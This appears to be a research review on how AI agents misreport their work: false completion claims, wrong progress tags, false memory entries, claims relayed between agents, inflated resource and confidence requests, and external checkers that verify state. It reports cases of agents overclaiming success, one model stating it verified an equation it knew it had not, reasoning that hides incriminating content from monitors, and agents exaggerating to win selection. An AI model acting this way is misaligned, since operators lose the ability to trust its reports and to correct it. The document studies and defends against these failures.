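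The word-frequency classifier was the better monitor on tau2-bench. When it could flag 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were false alarms. But it depends on the vocabulary of one domain, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse. Rewriting honest closings in a confident style also changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20–25% of cases. Operators can use such a tool to decide which reports to check first, but they should not use it to accept reports.

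### Reports from everyday programming

Benchmarks cannot show how often false reports occur in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real conversations between developers and coding agents in the SWE-chat collection. They compared 435 work reports with the agents' own records and found that 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of these, 57 contained three or more such claims.

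To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had retracted after a user challenged them. They sorted these into eleven subtypes within four categories, and a claim can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong repository |
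| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder contained ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed missing sound on one component without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" after a health check of the old one |

In both examples the agents had done real work, and some of their evidence was genuine. The 225 tests did pass, and the service was healthy. An operator who asked only for proof of work would have received it. The percentages cover only problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so silent omissions are probably underrepresented. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

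Even when someone caught a false report, resolving it took another 4.3 user turns on average and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and compare each with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector's macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms and averages over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.1%, compared with 80.4% for the simple question.

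Advani's judges did far worse than FaithDetector, but the two results are compatible because FaithDetector uses a newer model and only has to decide whether the record supports a claim, which is an easier task. The human annotators worked from the same record, so neither they nor the detector would necessarily have noticed if a tool had returned wrong information. In one case, an agent reported that installing a package had created a certain file, which installation normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues count this as a false alarm, but an operator might prefer the stricter standard on a production machine.

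### Claims about progress

Some programs that run agents use the agent's own reports during a task to decide whether it should continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, give an example from tau2-bench in which a customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. A GPT model declared the task done when the speed was 27.5 megabits per second, and the program stopped.

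To measure such reports at every stage, Wang and colleagues required the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four tags, indicating that it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and checking the simulation's state. They could not tell the first two stages apart this way, so they accepted either tag before the agent had acted.

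Four of the eleven models that went through all the telecom tasks usually left out the tag. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always included it. Their tags were correct at least 90% of the time before acting and about 88% of the time after completion, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between.

In the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags at that point named a stage that the task had already passed, such as "ready to act" after the agent had changed something. Premature claims of completion were therefore not the main problem. Naming an earlier stage can also be harmful. If the memory server's model had already cut the cache by 6 gigabytes but still reported that it was ready to do so, a control program that relied on this report might cut it again.

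Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, did much better in the middle, with 74% to 100% of tags correct. At completion, only 48% to 64% of their tags were correct, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. They may have used "completed" to mean that the customer had confirmed the solution. Astra's figures depend on removing a wrapper it put around its replies. A program that required the exact format would have read none of Astra's tags.

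Wang and colleagues then built a second test, StageIF, with scripted conversations that let them choose when a report was due. Most mid-task failures were missing reports, often because the model went straight on to its next action. A reminder at the end of the prompt helped by at most 9.3 percentage points, far too little to close the gap.

Removing a tool that the model needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system had a much larger effect, raising false completion from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The task was still unfinished, but the models may have been reporting that their own part was over, which a control program could easily mistake for the end of the task. Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

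In another comparison, a setup that relied on a completion marker had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than one that stopped when the model made no more tool calls. Of the runs with markers, 1.6% stopped because of a premature claim, while 22.7% stopped because the marker was missing. The two setups also had different instructions, so the marker may not account for the whole gap.

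### Misreading, training and omission

Some false reports come from misread evidence. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files the program had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", although this line can appear alongside errors. The agent had discarded the output that would have contradicted its report, and nothing in the case suggests that it did so on purpose.

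Misreading is a less convincing explanation for the false claims in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. If the agents had merely lost track of a file or two, the false claims should have come mostly from those that had read nearly everything. In runs with subagents, the main agent may have repeated a false claim from a subagent's summary.

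Smyth and colleagues suspect that training leads models to write misleading reports. Developers reward a model for results that a grader likes, and a grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims complete coverage to one that admits a gap. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI explained false claims by its earlier model o3 in a similar way, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

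Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then always have occurred together in training, and the difference would have appeared only on longer jobs. Harder training tasks might fix this, but better graders would not. OverclaimBench cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it measures finished models and does not vary their training.

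The progress tags are evidence against the idea that training taught models to exaggerate progress everywhere. That would have made most wrong tags false claims of completion, but most of them marked finished work as unfinished. Training may encourage exaggeration only in the final message, which graders usually see, and not in an unfamiliar tag in the middle of a conversation.

A model can omit things from a report without any motive. A summary leaves most things out, and a model may not mention the files it didn't read for the same reason. The missing reports in StageIF also look more like a neglected instruction than concealment. This explanation is weaker for OverclaimBench, because the prompt asked for the scope of the review. Whatever the reason for an omission, the effect is the same for the person who relies on the report.

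### Evidence of intent

A false report is a lie only if the model internally represents it as false, and most of these experiments were not designed to test that. OverclaimBench shows that the agent's own transcript contradicted the claim, but not that the model used that information when it wrote the report. AppWorld is weaker evidence because the agent may never have looked at the part of the database that would have revealed the failure. Wang and colleagues know which stage the simulation had reached, but not which stage the model believed it had reached. The admissions that Yang and colleagues collected came after a user had complained, so they have the same weakness as the explanation PocketOS's agent wrote after deleting the database.

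The most direct evidence comes from models' written reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, describes a case from inside the company. The model updated a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, "even though it knew it had not". The script had inserted the expected answer instead of computing it. OpenAI's monitor, also a language model, reached this conclusion with access to the model's reasoning. This is only one case, and the model also produces its written reasoning, so that reasoning may not show what led to the claim.

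Evidence of lying in models' written reasoning may become scarcer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A drop in the number of lies found this way could therefore mean either that models lie less or that their reasoning reveals fewer of their lies.

### What the developers report

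OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent the completion of its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It based the prediction on having the new model continue real conversations from the point where the old one had replied. OpenAI made many such comparisons and did not correct for the chance that some would look significant by luck. For coding agents, it lists "overclaiming success" among the common, mostly low-severity problems and advises users to supervise long tasks.

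Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Since OpenAI had classed overclaiming as mostly low-severity in the earlier card, this improvement may have little to do with how truthfully Astra reports its work.

Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that the card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 concludes that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". This conclusion is about the model's overall risk compared with that of earlier models, so it can be true of a model that misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

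Instructions can also lead a model to make false claims. Anthropic describes its model Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, because it complies more often with system prompt instructions to assert something it knows to be false. Operators should therefore be careful with instructions such as "always confirm that the change succeeded".

### Training models to admit failures

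Self-reports are still worth collecting, because no set of probes covers everything that can go wrong. The model on the memory server might mention that it assumed the six o'clock deadline was in the office's time zone. No counter would show that assumption, and a person who read the report could correct it in seconds.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get models to admit misbehavior more often. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a second output, called a confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating on a task doesn't lower that reward.

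In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the lengths right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. An operator would need to know what share of the misbehaviour went unconfessed, which cannot be calculated from this average alone. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

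In another, more encouraging OpenAI experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. As the model learned to exploit the grader, its main answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate, even though the grader for the confessions was just as weak. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account.

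An objection on the LessWrong page *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* is that honesty in confessions may stop being the easiest option as models get better at predicting which false statements will go unnoticed. A confession that "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original work. OpenAI calls the confession method a proof of concept and tested it only on a small scale.

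In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Anthropic researchers Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested other methods on models they knew to lie. They got the best results from further training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty, which an operator can try with almost no effort.

Honesty training cannot correct a mistake that the model has not detected. OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, the cause was nearly always confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions. An agent cannot report that it sent its code to the wrong repository if it has not detected the error.

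An admission of failure is more useful to a control program than a claim of success. If the program inspects the machine after every admission, a false one leads only to an unnecessary check. Unnecessary checks may be common, since the newest models in Wang and colleagues' test reported between a third and a half of their finished tasks as unfinished. The program must inspect the machine before it repeats any work, because a false admission could otherwise lead it to make the same change twice.

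## How a wrong report distorts later decisions

An inspection can catch a false report about a finished task before anyone acts on it. A control loop is harder to protect because the program acts on a new report every round, and each action changes the state that the next report describes. If every report contains the same error, the loop can settle at the wrong value while the reports show the target value.

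### A constant error in the measured state

Suppose the operator of the memory server wants 20 gigabytes free before a large data import. The control program frees memory by lowering the cache's limit. The cache is full, so each gigabyte taken off the limit frees one gigabyte. The program asks the model how much memory is free instead of reading the kernel's counter. The model's answer is always 6 gigabytes too high because its notes list an old reporting job as stopped, when the job is still running and using those 6 gigabytes.

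Let x be the true free memory in gigabytes, r the reported figure and b the error, so that r = x + b. In each round, the program closes a fraction k of the reported gap:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k × (20 − r(t))

If b = 6, k = 0.5 and 10 gigabytes are free at the start, the first report is 16 gigabytes. The program calculates a gap of 4 gigabytes and frees 2.

| Round | True free memory (GB) | Reported free memory (GB) | Memory the program then frees (GB) |
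|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 0.25 |
| Eventually | 14 | 20 | 0 |

The program stops making changes when the report reaches 20, at x = 20 − b, or 14. Tuning k does not help, since every value between 0 and 2 leads to the same 14 gigabytes.

No one can detect the error from the reports alone. Adding b to both sides of the equation gives r(t+1) = r(t) + k × (20 − r(t)), which does not contain b. A server that actually had 16 gigabytes free at the start, and whose model reported correctly, would produce the same reports: 16, 18, 19, 19.5.

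One independent reading can reveal b, the error in the model's report. If the kernel's counter shows 12 gigabytes free when the model reports 18, b is 6, and the program can subtract 6 from later reports. This works only while b stays the same. When the old job exits, the model's figure becomes correct, but a program that still subtracts 6 will keep cutting the cache until 26 gigabytes are free. If the counter is available every round, the program should use it instead of the report.

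Some errors show up in the reports. If the model overstated free memory by 60%, freeing 2 gigabytes would raise the reported figure by 3.2 gigabytes, and the program could detect the mismatch. An error of the same number of gigabytes each time is harder to find because the reported changes are all correct.

### Mixing the report with a sensor

A designer might average the report with a sensor reading. If the sensor is correct and has weight w, the program acts on this figure:

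w × x + (1 − w) × (x + b) = x + (1 − w) × b

The loop then settles (1 − w)b below the target. The server ends up with 17 gigabytes free if the weights are equal and 19.4 if the sensor gets 90% of the weight, and the error disappears only if the sensor gets all the weight.

Averaging reduces random errors because they partly cancel out. Suppose the sensor has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the report is always off by b. If the average gives the sensor weight w and the report weight 1 − w, its mean squared error is w²σ² + (1 − w)²b², which is smallest when w = b² / (b² + σ²). For a counter with σ = 0.1 gigabytes and a report with b = 6 gigabytes, the best w is 0.9997, so the report contributes almost nothing.

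Asking more models does not help if they share the error. Kurni (2026) notes in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents working from the same wrong source may all repeat its mistake, so a large majority can reflect a single error. If five models read the same notes about the reporting job, all five reports are 6 gigabytes too high, and so is their average. The report is more useful for comparison with the counter, since the program can act on the counter and alert an engineer when the report differs from it by more than, for example, one gigabyte.

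### False entries in an agent's notes

On the memory server, the error returned every round because the model treated its notes as fact. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that rewrite their notes after every step, using the previous notes, the last action and the new observation. A false claim can survive this process because the model copies it into the next version. In one run, traced claim by claim, false claims persisted even after observations contradicted them, though one run can't establish how often this happens. Choi and colleagues also warn against judging notes only by how few errors they keep, because notes that drop most of the history lose correct facts too.

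In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how false entries in an assistant's stored records of long conversations about text and images affect its later answers. In 133 cases, they changed a stored fact to a plausible wrong value, let the conversation run to its end and then asked about that fact. The assistant answered wrongly in 45% of cases, compared with 2% when they had only reordered the sentences in the record. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the false record as evidence, so a wrong answer can look well supported.

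The false entry raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the correct fact was not stored elsewhere, and by 10 points when it was. The independent reading in the control loop had a similar effect, although here the second source reduced the error without eliminating it.

Jiang and colleagues also had the model look for faults in its own memory. When they didn't say that its answer was wrong, the model found no fault in two-thirds of the cases with a false value. When they did, it mostly attributed the error to its final reasoning, because the record seemed to support the answer. They conclude that the model probably needs a signal from outside its memory to find an error that is consistently recorded in its memory.

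An error can also disappear from an agent's answers while remaining in its notes. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in the third turn of a 15-turn conversation and tracked it through the remaining turns. With one of their two small models, after subtracting the rate in clean conversations, the error appeared in 58% of answers one turn later and 4% at the end. It persisted longer in answers to direct questions about the fact.

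The same researchers then tried to remove the error three turns after planting it. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect on the direct questions, correcting only the notes removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. The tests used chat models with 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to a large model that runs a server. But an engineer who tells an agent that it was wrong should also check that the agent has corrected its notes.

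Some false memory entries lead to actions that make them look true. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in an agent's memory can shape its later work, which the agent then summarizes back into memory. Suppose the notes on the memory server contain the false rule "the reporting job never needs more than 8 gigabytes". The model keeps the job's limit at 8 gigabytes, the kernel enforces it, and the counter never shows more than 8. The model's next summary cites this correct reading as support for the rule. The counter measures how much memory the job used, and only another measurement, such as the time the job spends waiting for the swap area, can show that it needed more.

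### Claims that pass from agent to agent

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among subagents, and it often sees only their reports. If ten subagents each report correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten reports will be correct only about 60% of the time. *PCM* (2026) points out that a false claim accepted at one step becomes a premise for every later agent.

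On the memory server, a subagent might report that the replica is ready when it has evidence only that the copy command has ended. If the orchestrator relays this report accurately to the control program, comparing the two messages would not reveal the error. *PCM* proposes supporting each claim with log records from a service that the agent cannot control.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) documents a run in which an orchestrator had a subagent install a software add-on, received a report of success and ran no independent check before or after.

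*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a related failure on a small scale. GPT-4o, working alone, asked for clarification when a travel or trading request was ambiguous. The researchers split the work so that one agent interpreted the request and passed it to others to carry out. In four such tests, each run three times, the first agent never asked. In one test, it settled on a city called Springfield. In two of the tests, the receiving agents had enough information to notice the ambiguity, but they did not ask either. Here the guess passed down to subagents instead of up from them, but the receiving agents also acted on another agent's claim without checking it.

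Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of code fixes that one account had broadcast to all the agents on a live shared platform. Four fixes were not in the file that the announcement named, but this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The paper's own breakdown shows that the code existed elsewhere in all four cases, so the announcements may have given the wrong location for real fixes. One author also operates the account, so it is unclear how much a language model contributed to the announcements. The study did not measure whether any other agent acted on a wrong announcement.

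### Requests for a shared resource

These errors bring the model no advantage. An agent that requests resources for its own task, however, may gain from overstating what it needs.

Suppose three agents share 12 units of memory and each needs 4. If the control program divides memory in proportion to stated need, accurate requests give each agent 4. If one agent claims 8, the claims add up to 16, so that agent gets 12 × 8/16, or 6 units, and the other two get 3 each. The extra 2 units are useless to an agent that needs only 4, but the incentive to overstate need grows when memory is short. With 9 units to share, accurate requests would give each agent 3, while a claim of 8 would give one agent 4.5 and the others 2.25 each.

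Max-min fairness removes this advantage. The program raises all shares together from zero and stops raising an agent's share when its claim is met. It continues until it has met every claim or the resource runs out. Each agent therefore gets the smaller of its claim and a common level L:

share = min(claim, L)

With claims of 8, 4 and 4 on 12 units, each agent gets 4 and nothing is left. A claim only sets the point at which an agent's share stops growing. An agent that receives less than it claimed gets no more by raising its claim, and an agent whose claim is already met would gain only units it does not need. This holds only if the program equalizes the number of units. If it fills the same fraction of every claim instead, the agents get 6, 3 and 3 again. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) notes that such a rule is not strategy-proof, which means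 that users can gain by misstating their needs.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to several resources at once. For each user, the method finds the resource of which that user takes the largest fraction, and it equalizes these fractions across users. In an example from the slides by Ghodsi and colleagues, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Anna's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte (the names are added here). Under the method, Anna runs three tasks, which use two-thirds of the memory, and Ben runs two, which use two-thirds of the processors.

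If Ben claimed 4 processors per task, he would still get 6 processors but only 1.5 gigabytes. That is enough for one and a half of his real tasks, half a task less than he could run if he told the truth. *No justified complaints* (2011) draws the same general conclusion, that lying under this method brings no benefit and can harm the liar.

Strategy-proof rules remove the reward for a false claim but do not correct the claim. If three agents share 12 units, and one needs 2 while the others could each use 8, accurate claims give them 2, 5 and 5. If the first agent mistakenly claims 4, each gets 4, and the first leaves 2 of its units unused. A language model may well make such a mistake without any incentive.

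Measuring use instead of asking users what they need does not fully solve the problem either. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough. Some users ran programs that did nothing except occupy the processor, so the counters correctly measured use that did not reflect need.

The theory also has limits. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) points out that sharing equally at every moment can be very unfair over a longer period, because it ignores earlier large allocations. The paper proposes a method that counts them but lets users gain a limited amount by lying. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) describes a strategy by which users who inflate their demands get more resources even under the original method. This may be compatible with the earlier result, since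 a larger allocation does not always allow more useful work.

### Tests with language-model agents

Huang and colleagues had five agents share a server with a computing capacity of 20 units per round. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units, and more computing power always improved its work. If the total exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/total)². Each agent would have received 4 units if all five had requested 4, but only 2 if all five had requested 8.

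The agents requested too much under all three prompts. Telling them to put the server's limit ahead of their own work reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. However, the sharing rule encouraged over-requesting because an agent that asked for more could get more. If four agents request 4 units each and the fifth requests 8, the fifth gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. The test shows that agents over-request when doing so can get them a larger share, but it doesn't show that they would under max-min fairness.

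Stated confidence can also act as a request for resources or authority if a control program gives them to the most confident agent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, first recorded agents' confidence in their own contributions. They then asked again, telling the agents that those who reported the highest confidence would be selected and receive a payoff. Stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the selection threshold by exaggerating did so.

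Adding a reward for accuracy, based on the Brier score, reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of agents still crossed the threshold. Zhou and colleagues explain that an agent gains by exaggerating by d whenever B > ηd², where B is the number of points selection is worth and η is the weight of the accuracy reward. On the memory server, raising a stated 88% to 92% to pass the 90% threshold would lower the agent's accuracy reward by only 0.0016 points at a weight of 1. Two other reward rules, which cancelled the benefit of being selected, reduced the share of agents crossing the threshold to 2.1% and 0.8%. The agents in that test had explicit payoffs and a tool that calculated the payoff of every possible answer, so ordinary agents may exaggerate less.

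*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a strategy-proof procedure makes agents honest. Its agents ranked possible partners, and a fixed procedure matched them. The agents mostly told the truth under two strategy-proof procedures. Under procedures that weren't strategy-proof, some agents got better matches by misreporting, and others got worse ones.

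None of these experiments tested max-min fairness itself. Its main protection is that an agent asking for no more than an equal share gets the full amount it asks for, whatever the others claim. Equal shares would not suit the memory server, where the database needs more than the reporting job, so the operator can give each service a weight. The operator has to set the weights, because an agent that could set its own could inflate it.

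The operator also has to decide what counts as one agent. If one of the three agents sharing 12 units starts a copy of itself, and the copy separately claims 4, max-min fairness gives each of the four claimants 3 units. Together the agent and its copy get 6, as much as the agent would have got by inflating its claim under the proportional rule. The operator should therefore assign shares to services, and have any subagents draw on the share of the service that started them.

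## Checking a report against external state

A program has to query the other machine to find out whether a database replica has arrived, because no sharing rule can determine this. Several research groups now build systems around the rule that the component doing the work does not decide whether the work is done.

### Separating the work from the verdict

Most agent software breaks this rule. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) note in *Bounded Loops* that in the most widely used frameworks, a step ends when the agent's own output reports that it has ended. Developers who add a test usually keep it with the rest of the code, so the test is independent of the work only by convention.

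Bhardwaj and colleagues use a gate that holds back a report until a separate check accepts it. The agent has no permission to write to the gate. A step counts as done only after the gate has recorded a verdict, and the agent's claim does not affect that verdict. They prove this from the program's control flow. The proof guarantees that every finished step has a verdict, but a badly written check can still give the wrong one.

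The check should also read the result independently of the process that produced it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recommends reading a result through different code from the code that produced it, because some defects, such as file corruption during saving, don't show up inside the process that caused them. *Loop Engineering* (2026) recommends reading from a different system. For example, after a request to install a new version of a program, the check should query the running program for its version. The paper also recommends tying each piece of evidence to one version of the work. That rule would have stopped the coding agent that reported a new version as healthy after a health check of the old one.

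Kubernetes has long worked in a similar way. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers*, a controller repeatedly compares the desired state with the current state and makes or requests changes to bring them closer. Engineers call this a reconciliation loop. For a task that should run once, the operator creates a Job. The Job controller requests the programs that will run the task and marks the Job as finished once their work is done. This test is crude, because a program normally counts as successful if it exits without an error code, even if, for example, it wrote an empty backup.

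*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* extends the comparison to agents. Its controllers also track what policy has authorized, so they can cancel actions that exceeded their permissions as well as retry failed ones.

A reconciliation loop may never finish, and a Kubernetes cluster doesn't have to reach a stable state as long as its controllers can keep making useful changes. This suits a service that has to run all year. But the control program on the memory server is about to cut the local database to 8 gigabytes, and it has to establish by a certain time whether the replica is there.

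### A contract for one file copy

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, add a deadline. They adapt the service-level agreement, a contract that specifies how well a service must perform and how to measure it. Such agreements usually bind the provider, but their version, called a completion contract, binds the agent as the service's customer and covers a single task.

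They tested it on Onedata, which joins independently run storage sites into one service. Changes take time to travel between sites, so Onedata can accept a request well before the data arrives. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a file of 4,096 bytes to site B and confirm that it arrived. Before the agent receives the request, an operator fills in a template that sets the terms of the contract.

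The contract's most important term is the predicate, a condition on external state that a program can test. For this task, the number of bytes that site B holds for the file must equal the size recorded when the file was written. Onedata's status messages don't count, because they can run ahead of or lag behind the data. The contract also records the start time, a deadline 30 seconds later, the party responsible (the agent) and what to do if the copy fails.

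The checker is an ordinary program that tests the predicate and runs outside the agent's session. It can read the same kind of state that the agent's tools read, but it cannot change anything. Its readings never enter the agent's context, and it does not use the agent's report as evidence.

The checker reads the byte count at site B every 3 seconds. Suppose it finds 0 bytes through the 21st second and 4,096 at the 24th. The verdict is Fulfilled, and the gate releases the agent's report. If the readings succeed but none shows 4,096 bytes by the deadline, the verdict is Violated. If the checker cannot read enough to decide, the verdict is NotDetermined. The gate holds the report back in the last two cases.

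If the file arrives after 33 seconds, the verdict remains Violated. The later reading can guide recovery, but the record still shows that the copy was late. The delay matters because another job may have been waiting for the file, and an operator who looks only at the final state would miss it.

### Why two verdicts are not enough

If the checker had only two verdicts, success and failure, it would have to return one of them even when it could not read the external state. A verdict of success would accept unconfirmed work, and a verdict of failure might cause the agent to repeat a finished task.

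*FinVerify* (2026), a design for financial agents, accepts a claim only if every required check passes, and rejects it only if a deterministic check proves a violation. In all other cases it abstains, even when a learned model suspects an error. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a gateway that records "Unknown" when it cannot determine whether a change took effect. The system then queries the target instead of sending the operation again.

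When a checker cannot parse a file, the agent may have written it badly, or the checker's own reference file may be damaged. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the two cases can look identical but call for opposite responses. They distinguish them by who owns the file. Before the run, their system lists the files that the agent must not change. An unreadable file on that list counts as a failure of the check, while one that belongs to the agent counts as a failure of the work. A missing output file also counts against the work, because producing it was the agent's job.

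### Recovery by cause

A Violated verdict shows that the copy missed its deadline but not why. Orzechowski and colleagues look for the cause in the agent's calls and the service's responses.

In the tests, some models gave the site's everyday name where Onedata required an internal identifier. Onedata accepted the call and its health signals stayed green, but nothing arrived at site B. Waiting longer would not have helped, because the record contained no valid request for the right site. The system therefore attributed the failure to the agent and ran it again with the correct identifier and a new 30-second window. The gate released the second report only after the checker found the bytes at site B.

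| What the records show | Attributed cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No valid request for the right target in time | Agent | Run the agent again with the correct target |
| A valid request in time, but the data did not arrive by the deadline | Service | Wait and read the state again |
| Evidence of both problems | Both | Run the agent again, then wait |
| Too little evidence to decide | Neither | Escalate and check once more |

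Recovery stops after three cycles or 120 seconds. If the predicate still doesn't hold, the task ends as "unverified".

The attribution is less reliable than the verdict. The researchers slowed the network in 55 trials. The record contained enough evidence to identify the slowdown in 37 of them, and the system was right in all 37. In the other 18, the agent never made a valid request, so the slow network left no trace in the record. For 39 violations without an artificial fault, the researchers' blind judgement agreed with the system in 28. A wrong attribution can delay recovery, but it cannot make the gate accept an unfinished copy, because the gate depends only on the predicate.

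An agent can do damage by repeating an action that should happen only once, such as a payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a safeguard against this in a simulator. After an unclear response, such as a timeout, a read-only check looks for the intended result and returns true, false or unknown. The system retries only if the check returns false.

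One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% for an agent that first checked whether the action had already taken effect. An agent that checks can still read outdated state and wrongly conclude that nothing has happened. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying succeeded in about 80% of runs, and checking before a retry in about 72%. With so few runs, the difference may be due to chance, but the comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check.

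Recovery can also go on forever when a task has several steps. Suppose one step copies a database and the next redirects requests to the copy. If each step has its own allowance for sending the other back, and a repair also restores that allowance, the two can alternate without end. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore set one repair budget for the whole task. If step v may make m_v attempts and the task allows R repairs, then:

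maximum attempts = (R + 1) × Σ m_v

With three attempts for each of the two steps and two repairs, the limit is 3 × 6, or 18 attempts. An operator can work this out before the task starts.

### Five ways to decide that a task is done

Orzechowski and colleagues tested completion contracts with seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and five open models. One task was the file copy, and the other was to delete a file from every site. The predicate for the deletion was that the file's path no longer existed and no site still held any of its bytes. Each agent had five tools, only one of which could change anything.

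Each model ran eight times under each condition, for 56 trials per full set. In one set of copy trials, the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfer path. The delay exceeded the deadline, so no copy could arrive in time, even though calls succeeded and the service looked healthy.

In the first round of trials, the checker recorded the state but did not hold back any reports, so the researchers could apply five completion policies to the same runs. A false accept occurs when a policy passes work that missed the requirement, and a false alarm occurs when a policy does not pass work that met the requirement.

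| Policy | Copy: false accepts (of 23 violations) | Copy: false alarms (of 33 successes) | Delayed copy: false accepts (of 56 violations) | Deletion: false accepts (of 16 violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Accept unless a call fails or a health alarm goes off | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Have a model judge the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the state once, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
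| Read the state until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are there by construction, because that policy's verdicts were the reference for the other four.

The first row is the most worrying for an operator. In the ordinary copy trials, 21 of the agents' 45 reports of success were false. Health monitoring did worse than self-report when the network was slow, because no call or component had failed.

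The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, almost never accepted a violation, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 successful copies. It accepted none of the 56 deletions, although 40 had succeeded. This judge was too cautious to be useful, whereas Advani's judges were too easily persuaded by confident reports. All of them had only the transcript, which does not show the actual state of the sites.

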